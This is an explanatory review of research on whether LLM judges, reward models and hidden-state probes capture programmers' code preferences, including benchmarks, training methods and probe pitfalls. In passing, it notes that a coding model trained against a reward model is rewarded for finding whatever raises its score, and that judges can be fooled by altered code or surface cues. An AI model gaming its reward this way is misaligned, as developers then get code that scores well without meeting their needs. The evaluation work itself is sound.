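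Each coefficient β measures how strongly a criterion predicts the choice when the other scores stay the same. Subtracting the developers' coefficient from the judge's shows whether the judge gives the criterion more or less weight than developers do. For GPT-5 on completions, the difference for "functional and logical alignment" is +0.574. Since e^0.574 is about 1.8, a better score on this criterion multiplies the odds that GPT-5 chooses a completion by a factor about 1.8 times as large as the factor for developers.

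The main differences are:

- On completions, judges give too much weight to whether the logic does what it should, and too little to clarity.
- On chat, they give too much weight to explanations of the code, and too little to details specific to the user's problem.
- On edits, they tend to give too little weight to clarity, although Skywork Critic gives it too much.

One completion pair was for a function that counts how many consecutive days a stock price has stayed at or below today's level. The developer chose the version that set the first day's value explicitly. Of the eight judges that kept their choice after the swap, five chose the other version, which treated every day the same way.

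The regression gives surprisingly little support for the shop reviewer's two complaints. No individual judge differs detectably from developers on conciseness in any setting, or on error handling in completions and edits, the settings whose rubrics have a criterion for it. For edits, one small reward model does overweight a related criterion, on data types and handling errors gracefully. If judges tend to favour defensive checks more than developers do, 500 pairs per setting weren't enough to detect it.

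Two statistical problems make the individual differences hard to trust. The paper finds 35 significant gaps in 390 comparisons (13 judges on 30 criteria), but about 20 would appear by chance at the 5% level. The test also treats the developers' coefficients as exact, although they are estimated from the same 500 pairs, so the number of false positives is probably higher. The results that pool all the judges are more reliable.

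The other problem is that random noise in choices shrinks logistic coefficients towards zero. If developers choose more erratically than judges, perhaps because they vote within seconds, judges will seem to give too much weight to everything developers like, even if the two groups have identical tastes. That could explain some of the extra weight judges give functionality, but not why they give clarity less weight than developers do.

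Finally, the criteria come from language models, and GPT-5.1 judges which response meets them better. Its scores were stable when the researchers repeated the process (a correlation of 0.91), but stable scores can still differ from the developers' own judgments of clarity.

### Preferences stated in words and shown in code

TRACE uses developers' real choices, so its pairs differ in many ways at once. Mokhova and colleagues use 2,944 pairs that each differ along only one axis: commenting (26% of pairs), complexity (35%), modularity (24%) or readability (15%). Complexity is how running time and memory use grow with input size, modularity is the number of functions and modules per line, and readability is a score that combines features such as line length and the number of loops.

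For commenting and modularity, the researchers took existing code that scored low and had the model CodeGemma-7B rewrite it to score high. They checked the rewrites by hand, partly to make sure they didn't look machine-written. For complexity and readability, both versions were human-written code from public collections of algorithms.

The 73 experts who rated the pairs had first passed a test in which they had to identify, for example, the more heavily commented snippet. Three experts rated each pair on the 0-to-5 scale described earlier.

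The test described earlier, which compares a model's choices between descriptions with its choices between snippets, doesn't use these ratings. The researchers ran it in separate sessions, in one session, and with two worked examples in the prompt. The table shows how often the two choices matched and how often a model picked the same option after the options were swapped. Random guessing would score about 50% on both measures.

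| Model | Match, separate sessions | Same choice after swap | Match, with examples | Same choice after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 55% | 72% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50% | 40% | 63% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% | 30% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% | 18% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% | 29% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Prometheus-13B | 11% | 0% | 99% | 0% |

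None of the models does well on both measures. Llama 3 70B comes closest, although it is older than the three commercial models. Putting both questions in one session made Claude even less consistent, with a match of only 15%, so lack of access to its earlier answer can't explain the inconsistency.

Order bias can produce low match scores as well as high ones. Prometheus-13B never kept its choice after a swap, so it must have been answering by position, regardless of the code. In separate sessions, it mostly gave one letter for the descriptions and the other for the code, so its choices appeared to contradict its stated preference 89% of the time. With two examples in the prompt, it gave the same letter to both questions and appeared almost perfectly consistent.

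The commercial models' results are harder to interpret because the models chose by position on some pairs and not on others. It would help to know the match score on only the pairs where a model chose the same code in both orders, but Mokhova and colleagues don't report it. GPT-5 mini's 25% probably includes some real reversals, but we can't tell how many from the published scores.

The experts did not take this test themselves. They passed a qualification task, which showed that they could tell which code had more comments but not that their choices always followed a general preference. A programmer who says she prefers minimal comments could reasonably choose the commented version of an unfamiliar algorithm. If experts' stated preferences matched their choices only 70% of the time, 100% would be the wrong target for a model.

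Mokhova and colleagues compared models with the experts in a separate experiment. Five models rated the pairs on the same scale, with a prompt that explained how the snippets differed. GPT-5 mini's ratings had the most human-like distribution, but on individual pairs they were among the furthest from the experts' ratings. A model could match the experts' distribution exactly by shuffling their ratings among the pairs.

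The other models mostly gave extreme ratings. Even so, some models' ratings appear to be closer to the experts' ratings than the experts' ratings are to each other. On average, two experts' ratings differed by 1.74 points, while Qwen3-Coder-30B's ratings differed from the experts' by 1.25 points.

These two figures aren't comparable, because the experts' figure is the average distance between individual experts, while the model's is its distance from the experts' mean. For example, the experts rated the Fibonacci pair 5, 1 and 1. The distances between them are 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.7. The mean rating is 2.3, so a model that answers 2 is only 0.3 away, even though no expert answered 2. Comparing each expert with the mean of the other two would be fairer, and here it gives an average distance of 2.7.

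The researchers also read 20 complexity pairs on which GPT-5 mini disagreed with at least one expert. It sometimes judged code by its typical running time when experts cared about the worst case, which is a defensible difference in priorities. In other cases, it made mistakes about the code, choosing an inefficient solution because it looked simple or overlooking a known fact about an algorithm's speed. A label or rating alone doesn't distinguish these mistakes from differences in priorities.

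### Judging code with and without its output

Model judges usually have to read code without running it, but the people whose choices they predict may have seen what it does. *BigCodeArena* measures the effect of this difference. On its site, users give a task to two anonymous models, run and edit the resulting programs, and then vote. Many tasks call for something visible, such as a web page, a game or a diagram.

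The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. The researchers kept 4,731 in which the user had at least two exchanges with the models and ran the code. The votes from these conversations make up BigCodeReward, a benchmark in which a judge predicts whether the user voted for A, B or a tie. The researchers tested 15 models as judges with the code alone, and again with its output, which could be text, a screenshot or a plot.

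| Judge | Code only | Code and output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Seeing the output helped 13 of the 15 models. The gain was especially large for diagrams, where Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 55.0% to 71.8%, because it is hard to tell from source code whether a diagram will look right. Some errors in the code-only condition therefore came from missing information. The two InternVL3 models got worse, which suggests they handled the extra images badly, since their ability to judge the code itself hadn't changed.

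These scores aren't comparable with TRACE's, because there are three possible answers. Random guessing scores 33%, and always giving the most common answer would score more. The "tie" label also combines votes for "tie" with votes for "both bad", so when both programs are broken, a judge that identifies the less broken one gets no credit.

Even with the output, the judge gets only the final response from each conversation and the program's opening screen, while the user could click through the application. Judges might achieve higher scores if they could use the programs themselves.

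But the gain from output is weak evidence about whether judges track the preferences of people who read code, because users of the site are often choosing the better application. The compact and guarded order functions return the same total, so running them would not help the judge predict the reviewer's choice.

### What can make a score too low

A judge may recognise preferences and still score badly because of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues added cues to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority or irrelevant material, but kept the pairs of good and bad solutions the same. A GPT-based judge picked the better set of unit tests 77.5% of the time with the plain prompt, but only 62.5% with the irrelevant material added. Only the prompt changed, so the 15-point drop doesn't reflect how well the model can judge tests under good conditions.

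The prompt may also leave out part of the file. Mittal and colleagues had to cut completion prompts that were too long for Atla Selene 1. The judge's overall accuracy was 18% on the cut prompts and 47% on those that fitted. Long files could be harder for other reasons, and one of the reward models did better on cut prompts in two of the three settings. Lost context explains only part of the gap between the judges, since most did worse than the best one even when the whole prompt fitted.

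More context might help in a way that nobody can test with these files. For example, a judge given only the guarded order function can't determine that its checks are redundant.

A score well below chance can be evidence that a judge responds to what people care about. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's choices between answers to academic and legal questions with those of Reddit users, and found that they agreed only about 30% of the time. On the academic questions, people tended to prefer short, informal answers, while GPT-5.1 tended to prefer long, formal ones. Reversing GPT-5.1's choices would have predicted the users' choices about 70% of the time. The problem was the direction of its preferences, and a prompt asking it to predict Reddit users' choices might have fixed part of it.

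A model can also carry information about a preference in its hidden states without using it in its answer, so no prompting test can show that the information is absent.

### What can make a score too high

The opposite error is to credit a judge with understanding when it relies on a surface cue. The cues that Zhao and colleagues added often raised accuracy when they favoured the correct answer, and lowered it sharply when they favoured the wrong one. A researcher who tested only the favourable case would conclude that the judge had improved.

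Surface cues in the code can have the same effect. *CodeJudgeBench* found that judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the solutions, although who wrote a solution has no bearing on whether it is correct. This was true even of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge least affected by order. The paper suggests that judges may be reacting to coding style or formatting. Swapping the order of the candidates doesn't correct for this, because each solution keeps its style in either position.

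A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Not all of this is favouritism, because in about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, one response fulfilled a harmful request and the other didn't. Their data excludes questions with an objectively correct answer, and the size of the effect for code is unknown. But if people preferred OpenAI's code in a set of votes, this tendency would raise GPT-5.1's accuracy even if the model didn't understand why they preferred it.

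Length is the easiest cue to check. Suppose that developers chose the shorter code in 65% of pairs. A rule that always picks the shorter code scores 65% and survives every swap, which would put it near the top of TRACE's results. Now suppose that a judge is right on 80% of the pairs where developers chose the shorter code, but on only 35% of the others. Its accuracy is:

0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.64

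Giving the two groups equal weight reduces the judge's overall accuracy from a figure that looks clearly better than chance to (80 + 35)/2 = 57.5%. When length is a misleading cue, the judge is right only 35% of the time. Researchers could report accuracy separately for the two groups, and split results the same way for comments, error handling and other visible features.

Pairs are more informative when the cue and the preference conflict. For example, the shop's reviewer might accept a longer function with input checks in the code that receives customer orders, where a price can actually be missing. A judge that picks the longer version there and the shorter version of `order_total` can't be relying on length alone.

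## What training on preference data adds

A model that judges code badly when prompted may still be able to learn what programmers prefer. To test this, researchers train it on pairs of code samples labeled with the programmers' choices, then test it on new pairs. For the shop's reviewer, they would adjust the model's weights to predict a few thousand of her decisions, then test it on decisions it hadn't seen.

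A high score after this training shows that the two candidates contain enough information to predict the choice, and that this model could learn to extract it from this many examples. It doesn't show that the model represented the preference beforehand. If the reviewer rejected every function longer than ten lines, a model that had no representation of programmers' preferences could learn her rule from a few hundred labels.

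Testing the same model before training helps show what training added, but the improvement can overstate how much the model learned about reviewers' preferences. It may already have represented those preferences and learned only that the question was about them, or how to give a usable answer. The amount of data the model needed is also informative. If fifty pairs bring it close to its final accuracy, it either represented the distinction already or picked up an easy cue such as length. If accuracy keeps rising over hundreds of thousands of pairs, training is probably supplying much of the model's information about preferences.

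### How CodeFavor trains a model to choose

Liu and colleagues developed CodeFavor, a method for training small models to choose between two pieces of code. The input consists of the instruction, the two candidates and a criterion. For the order function, the criterion could be avoiding redundant checks. The model chooses by comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. In a second version, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

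The training pairs come from two sources:

- **Commits.** The model Llama 3 70B reads 22,469 changes that programmers made to Python code. It explains each change, discards the trivial or unclear ones, and rewrites the old and new code to bring out the difference. It also writes the instruction and the criterion. The new code counts as preferred. This gives 20,641 pairs.
- **Critiques.** The smaller Llama 3 8B attempts 50,661 programming tasks, and the 70B model reviews its code. If the larger model finds a significant flaw, it states the criterion that the code fails and writes a revision, which counts as preferred. This gives 41,595 pairs.

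The researchers show each pair in both orders, train one model on each source, and average the weights of the two.

### What the training improved

The table gives accuracy on CodePrefBench, where tools label the first three objectives and developers label the last. "Trained" means the version of CodeFavor that answers with a single token. The results are from 2024, and current models may do much better.

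| Predictor | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 79.9% | 98.1% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 78.3% | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8% | 81.2% | 99.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3 70B (the critic) | 55.7% | 76.0% | 96.6% | 63.8% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 51.4% | 69.7% | 82.9% | 66.2% |
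| Mistral Nemo 12B, trained | 58.0% | 76.1% | 96.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.4% | 75.1% | 52.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 56.8% | 75.3% | 92.3% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.5% | 71.9% | 90.3% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 58.0% | 73.0% | 95.2% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 66.6% | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 62.4% | 64.8% | 95.7% | 60.7% |

Developers scored at least 16 points higher than every model on correctness. The best models scored higher than developers on efficiency and security, although the developers' security score is low mainly because they saw no difference within most pairs.

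Training clearly improved the small models on correctness, where they had scored near chance. All four outperformed the critic that produced their training data. This is possible because the critic never had to identify the better of two solutions. For commits, its input showed which version came later, and for critiques, it wrote the preferred version itself.

The largest improvement in the paper is harder to interpret. After Gemma 2 9B was trained to write out its reasoning, its average over the three verifiable objectives rose from 60.1% to 77.4%, and security accounts for more than four fifths of that rise. But the untrained Gemma's score and uncertainty range imply that it declined to choose on about 95% of the security pairs and got half credit for each. It was right on all of the few pairs where it did choose. Training certainly taught Gemma to give an answer, but it may not have improved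 its knowledge of security much.

The gains on human preference are small. Single-token answers improved by 2.0 points on average and written answers by 4.9, but with only 145 pairs, a single pair changes a score by 0.7 points. Mistral Large 2 had the highest score without any of this training, at 71.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 79%. Most of the models in the table have scores within that interval.

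The trained models also depended on being given the criterion to judge by. Without it, accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one model and from 91.8% to 73.9% for another. People choosing between two working functions rarely state their criterion, so a model that predicts their choices has to infer what they care about.

CodeFavor's default models couldn't have learned the shop reviewer's view of comments, because the researchers removed comments from the training code. They had reason to, since putting comments back at test time made the models 4 to 6 points worse at picking correct code, possibly because good comments make faulty code look right.

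### Whose judgement the labels carry

One objection to CodeFavor is that it teaches a stronger model's preferences rather than people's. In the critique pairs, Llama 3 70B identifies the faults in the code and writes the version labeled as better. If it tends to add defensive checks, the pairs will label guarded functions as preferred over compact ones.

A test where the same model wrote and reviewed the code shows some sign of this kind of bias. The 8B model approved 27.2% of its own first attempts, while the 70B model approved 17.9% of them. The 8B model may simply have missed more flaws, though.

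Commits may answer the objection, because a programmer chose to replace the old code with the new. But in CodeFavor, the 70B model selects the commits, rewrites both versions and generates a description of the improvement, so little of the programmer's judgement remains beyond which version replaced the other.

Liu and colleagues also tested models trained on only one of the sources. The table shows their results averaged over the four small models. Results for the trained models are also averaged over both ways of answering.

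| Training pairs | Correctness | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 61.8% |
| Commits | 51.7% | 64.5% |
| Critiques | 58.6% | 62.1% |

Training on critiques mainly improved the models' judgments of correctness, while training on commits, with half as many pairs, mainly improved their predictions of developers' choices. We would expect this if commits reflect some human taste and critiques don't. But the difference on human preference is only three or four pairs out of 145, so this is weak evidence.

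### Learning readability from commits

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, use commits on a much larger scale and leave the programmers' code as it was. They cover five criteria (correctness, running time, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security) and eight programming languages. Their mining process has five main steps:

1. They collect changes to single files from openly licensed projects on GitHub.
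2. A small classifier for each criterion picks out the relevant changes.
3. They keep changes from merged pull requests that nobody later reverted, in projects with at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues.
4. Several language models must agree that the change has one clear purpose.
5. A language model writes an instruction that either version could answer.

The training set has more than 350,000 pairs, drawn from commits, programming contests and model-written code. The benchmark has about 8,900 pairs, and its commits come from different projects and a later period than the training commits.

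The researchers train reward models, which give each piece of code a score r without seeing the alternative. The standard Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(first is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the compact order function scores 1.5 and the guarded one 0.5, the difference of 1 gives a 73% probability that the compact one is chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. Swapping the positions of the two functions can't change the choice, because the model scores each one separately.

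The Themis models do better on correctness than on readability, except for the smallest. The other reward models show the same pattern more strongly.

| Reward model | Correctness | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Themis 32B | 94.3% | 87.6% |
| Themis 8B | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Themis 0.6B | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| Athene 70B | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2 8B | 87.3% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 70B | 88.8% | 65.8% |

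The smallest Themis model beats Athene on readability with less than a hundredth of the parameters, but scores more than 10 points lower on correctness. Judging correctness seems to depend on a model's general ability, while most of the readability lead probably comes from training on the right kind of preference pairs. The readability score is therefore good evidence that models can learn this preference, but not that they had it before this training.

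Paul and colleagues also trained 8B models on one criterion at a time. They report that these models beat most existing reward models even on the other criteria, but this doesn't hold for readability. The model trained only on correctness scored 62.3% on readability, lower than 12 of the 18 existing models of similar size. Training only on readability pairs gave 71.1%, compared with 86.1% for the full mixture. The full mixture may have done better because the other criteria helped, or just because it had more data.

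It is less clear whether the Themis models learned to recognise code that people find readable. About 91% of the benchmark's readability pairs were mined in the same way as the training commits, and the preferred code is always the newer version. A model could therefore do well by spotting signs of newer code, such as recent language features, even if no one finds that code easier to read. Some style commits were also made only to satisfy a linter or style guide, so they record a team's rule. Researchers could check whether programmers prefer the newer version by showing them both without saying which came first and asking which they would rather maintain.

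A separate test suggests that small reward models rely heavily on surface cues. On pairs of correct and incorrect code altered to fool a judge, the 32B model chose correctly 81% to 83% of the time, while the 0.6B model did so 50% to 53% of the time. A reward model used to train a coding model faces a similar problem, because the coding model is rewarded for finding whatever raises its score.

### Training a model to write preferred code

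Developers can also use preference pairs to change what a model writes. *Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation* (Yin, Ni and Yang, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. It is the published version of *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*.

They expect fine-tuning alone to be enough for preferences with a verifiable best answer, which they take to include correctness, security and code smells (patterns that often signal deeper problems). They expect DPO after fine-tuning to help with efficiency, complexity and conciseness.

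Their reasoning depends on what each method rewards. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the preferred code y⁺, ideally to 1. DPO compares it with the rejected code y⁻:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π₀ is a response's probability before DPO training, and π is its probability under the model being trained. The parameter β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is the function used above to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The formula depends only on the gap between the two responses, so training can make both less likely.

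In the paper's example, a model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.3, the rejected one 0.2, and a third response 0.5. Perfect fine-tuning changes these to 1, 0 and 0. DPO can also reach its minimum loss at 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which makes the preferred response less likely and gives most of the probability to a response that nobody compared. This could help if the third response is faster than any known solution. It would be risky for the shop's reviewer, since the third response might have even more checks than the guarded version.

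The results fit the prediction for verifiable preferences quite well. On correctness, fine-tuning alone matched or beat the two methods combined for all six models. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 20.8% of problems within five attempts before training, 27.0% after fine-tuning alone, and 25.8% after both methods. Fine-tuning alone also did better on code smells by a similar measure. On security, each approach did better for three models.

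The prediction for the other preferences holds best for conciseness. Among working solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the share shorter than a reference solution rose from 43.3% to 94.9% with fine-tuning, then to 97.7% with DPO added. Adding DPO raised this share for all six models. For complexity, fine-tuning alone produced a simple, working solution to more problems than fine-tuning with DPO did in five of the six models. Many of these differences are only a few problems out of 500.

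Yin and colleagues also tried a single method that moves from imitation towards DPO as the model becomes more confident. With this method, five models solved more problems concisely than with the two-step approach, but four models solved fewer problems than with fine-tuning alone.

None of the training labels record a person's choice between two programs. In the conciseness pairs, the preferred solution is the shortest one that works, and the rejected one is the longest. The preferred solutions average 114 tokens and the rejected ones 756, a far bigger gap than most reviewers would have to judge.

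The researchers asked ten engineers to check the measures of conciseness and complexity, and the engineers agreed with the measures on 96.0% and 94.6% of the solutions. But the engineers rated most solutions better than the reference, so always answering "better" would have matched them 86% and 90% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.83 for conciseness and 0.68 for complexity, where 1 is perfect. The engineers also judged only whether the code was more concise or less complex, not whether they preferred it. The study shows that training can make models write much shorter code, but it only assumes that programmers want code this short.

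### What people's votes add without retraining

Labels can also improve a judge whose weights stay fixed. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge and takes its labels from BigCodeReward, where people ran two programs and voted for one of them or a tie. With a single prompt, the judge matches 60.4% of 3,785 votes.

The researchers set aside another fifth of the dataset to learn from. For each vote, a language model generates a possible reason for the person's choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the votes with the judge's own choices and summarises what the judge tends to miss or overrate. Adding this summary to the prompt raises accuracy to 63.3%, and adding advice for each type of task, such as games or web design, raises it to 64.4%.

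In the full method, the judge lists criteria for the task, compares the programs on each one, drops any verdict that changes when the programs' order is swapped, and then decides. This method reaches 66.3%. Breaking the decision into criteria without the guidance from votes gives 62.2%, so the guidance accounts for most of the improvement.

Existing methods that score each program separately against a list of criteria did worse than the single prompt, at 48.1% to 55.0%. Replacing the separate scores with direct comparisons raised the best of these methods to 61.8%. Separate scoring works for the Themis models, but those models are trained on pairs and give continuous scores. Paul and colleagues found that reward models that write their scores as text often do badly because the scores are too coarse to distinguish similar code.

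The judge's weights never changed, so it must already have been able to apply much of the advice once given it. Part of its problem was that it lacked information about what the voters cared about, although some of the gain could come from learning how often they call a tie.

The objection about a stronger model's taste applies here too, because language models supplied the reasons behind the votes. So Li and colleagues also had the judges write their own guidance. Qwen reached 65.2% this way, slightly less than with Sonnet's guidance. Another judge, Gemma 4 31B, did better with its own guidance (64.5%) than with Sonnet's (63.7%). Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the votes rather than Sonnet's taste.

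## Reading human preference from hidden states

Training a reward model changes the model's weights, so a good result may reflect what the training added. To find out what the model represented before that training, researchers freeze its weights and train a linear probe on its hidden states.

The preference studies described here use choices between replies in general conversations. They show how the method works and how it can go wrong, but they are only indirect evidence about code.

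### How a linear probe works

For the order functions, the procedure has five steps:

1. The model reads the task and the compact function. The researchers record the hidden state at one layer and one token, usually the last.
2. The model reads the task and the guarded function in a separate pass, and the researchers record the same layer and token.
3. They repeat this for many pairs and set some pairs aside for testing.
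4. They fit the probe to the remaining pairs, using the reviewer's choices as labels.
5. They count how often the probe picks the preferred function in the held-out pairs.

Researchers often use the hidden state at the last token because the model has processed the whole function by then. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses it for 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a front page. Others average the hidden states over many tokens.

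*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) found that probes for preference work best in the middle and later layers. In a small Qwen model with 28 layers, accuracy peaked around layer 15. Researchers should choose the layer using separate validation pairs, because the best of 28 test scores would be partly due to luck.

A hidden state h is a list of numbers, often a few thousand of them. The probe has one weight for each number, and its score w·h is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights. One way to train it is to label each reply separately as chosen or rejected:

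P(the reply was chosen) = σ(w·h + b)

Here b is a constant, and σ is the same function that turns a difference in reward scores into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of −log P over the chosen replies and −log(1 − P) over the rejected ones. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights trained on a few hundred pairs could otherwise fit chance patterns in the training data.

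The other way is to train the probe on difference vectors. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, subtract the rejected reply's hidden state from the chosen reply's and label the result 1. They also reverse the sign of the vector and label that copy 0. Without the reversed copies, every label would be 1, and a probe with a constant term could fit the data by always predicting 1.

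The reversed copy adds no information about the pair. If d is the difference vector and the probe has no constant term, reversing the sign of d changes the probability from σ(w·d) to 1 − σ(w·d). The label also flips, so both copies contribute the same loss, −log σ(w·d).

### Why a difference probe still scores each answer separately

It is tempting to conclude that a probe trained on differences has found a comparison inside the model. Let h₁ be the hidden state for the compact function and h₂ the one for the guarded function. The probe computes:

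w·(h₁ − h₂) = w·h₁ − w·h₂

The right-hand side gives each function its own score and then subtracts one score from the other. A probe trained on single replies ranks a pair the same way, because its constant cancels out: (w·h₁ + b) − (w·h₂ + b) = w·h₁ − w·h₂. The two training methods can produce different weights, but both probes work like a reward model that scores each function separately.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The first rises with the amount of defensive checking in a function, and the second rises with how well the function matches the rest of the file. Training produced the weights w = (−1, 2).

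| | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Compact function | (1, 3) | −1 + 6 = 5 |
| Guarded function | (4, 2) | −4 + 4 = 0 |
| Compact minus guarded | (−3, 1) | 3 + 2 = 5 |

The difference vector scores 5, which is exactly the gap between the separate scores.

Scoring each function separately can't reproduce some preferences. A reviewer might choose the shorter of two functions if their lengths differ by more than two lines, and otherwise the one with more comments. Given functions of 4, 6 and 8 lines, with 0, 1 and 2 comments respectively, she prefers the 6-line function to the 4-line one and the 8-line function to the 6-line one, but the 4-line function to the 8-line one. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices, so every linear probe gets at least one of them wrong.

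A successful linear probe therefore can't show whether a model encodes preference as a comparison. In all three preference studies below, the model reads the two replies in separate passes, so the hidden state for one reply contains no information about the other. To look for an encoded comparison, researchers would have to probe a model that had read both replies in one prompt.

### The looped-transformer study

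*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) sets out this algebra while correcting its earlier version, which claimed that preference is "predominantly relational". The model is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. The data is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which a person chose one of two final replies from an assistant.

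The first version reported very high accuracy in reading the preference both with a linear probe on difference vectors and with an "evaluator", a 4.7-million-parameter neural network that reads the hidden states from all four loops. A probe that labelled one reply at a time did much worse than chance, and the paper presented this as evidence that the preference information was in the comparison between replies.

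| | Version 1 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on differences | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe labelling single replies | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The evaluator's score came mostly from a bias toward whichever reply came first. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. When that test is repeated, the evaluator picks the preferred reply 94.9% of the time, but only 19.2% of the time when that reply is placed second. On 75.8% of the pairs, it picks the first reply regardless of the order.

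The evaluator in effect adds an average bonus of 1.26 to whichever reply comes first. Suppose that on content alone it favours the wrong reply by 0.5. If the human-preferred reply comes first, it wins by 1.26 − 0.5 = 0.76, and the test counts the answer as correct. If it comes second, it loses by 1.26 + 0.5 = 1.76. Averaging the two orders cancels the bonus and leaves the wrong reply ahead by 0.5, which matches the evaluator's judgement of the content.

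Version 1 had checked for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The two scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. But adding the same bonus to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the check couldn't detect the problem.

The scoring rule also affects measured accuracy after the swap. The figures above imply that the evaluator keeps its choice on only about 24% of pairs and is right on about 79% of those. Accuracy measured only on those pairs would therefore look far better than the 64.7% the evaluator achieves on all pairs when the bonus cancels.

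The linear probe's 84.5% came from a leak between training and test data. Each pair produced a difference vector and its negative, and version 1 split these rows randomly between the training and test sets. A test row could therefore be the negative of a training row, and a probe that had fitted one automatically got the other right.

This kind of leak can produce high accuracy even when the labels are random. Suppose that 80% of the rows are for training and the probe has enough weights to fit them all. About 80% of the test rows have a reversed copy in training, so the probe gets them right. It gets about half of the remaining 20% right by chance, for a total accuracy of about 90%.

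The same mistake pushed the single-reply probe below chance. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same conversation was in the training data with the opposite label. The probe had learned features of particular conversations, so it tended to give the test reply the other reply's label. Splitting the data by pair raised its accuracy to just above chance.

The second version fixed the leak but introduced an error that made the difference probe's score too low, at 56.5%. It kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, but the conversations in a pair differ only in the final reply, so this made 615 of the 8,000 held-out pairs identical. Another 34 pairs were identical before the cut. The scoring rule counted all 649 as errors, and giving them half credit raises the score to 60.6%. The same error could easily occur with code, for instance if two versions of a long file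 differ only near the end.

With these problems fixed, the probe scores 61.5% (95% interval 60.5% to 62.6%), clearly above chance. Length alone doesn't explain this result, since always picking the longer reply scores 51.8%, and a classifier that combines length with the overall size of the hidden states scores 52.9%. Kirin didn't test the probe on pairs matched for length, so the probe may still rely on length in subtler ways.

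A linear probe trained on single replies instead of differences ranks 60.8% of pairs correctly. The 0.7-point gap between the two probes is within the margin of error, so version 1's main evidence that the model encodes a comparison no longer holds.

Nonlinear networks can test whether reading both replies together helps. One network scored each reply separately and reached 64.9%, while another took both hidden states at once and reached 65.6%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, a result Kirin had decided in advance to treat as unresolved. Two further comparisons, one on another version of Ouro, found no benefit from reading the replies together. Even if a small benefit exists, scoring the replies separately captures most of what these networks can extract.

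All these figures come from one small model family and one dataset. They are also lower bounds on the information in the hidden states, since a better method of reading them might extract more.

### Whether pretrained models already separate the replies

Galatolo and Beloucif compared models before and after preference training. They trained probes on three datasets for each of three models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The labels in HH-RLHF come from people, and those in UltraFeedback and Nectar come from AI feedback.

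| Dataset | Pretrained models | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.7–61.5% | 57.7–61.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 60.2–62.6% | 60.0–62.8% |
| Nectar | 75.3–79.0% | 76.3–80.4% |

Preference training made little difference to any of these results, so pretrained models already carry some information that predicts which reply was chosen. However, the best accuracy is for predicting an AI system's choices. The pretrained models predict the human choices about as well as Kirin's linear probe does.

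Memorisation is unlikely to explain the result on Nectar. Galatolo and Beloucif repeated the test with Llama 2, which Meta released four months before Nectar appeared, and the probe scored 78.3%.

They argue that about 60% is close to the best possible score on HH-RLHF, because human annotators agree only about 63% of the time. But the rate at which two people agree is usually lower than the best possible score. If annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25% and a best possible score of about 75%. The best possible score would be as low as 63% only if annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. Kirin's nonlinear networks score about 65% on this dataset, so the linear probes probably have room to improve.

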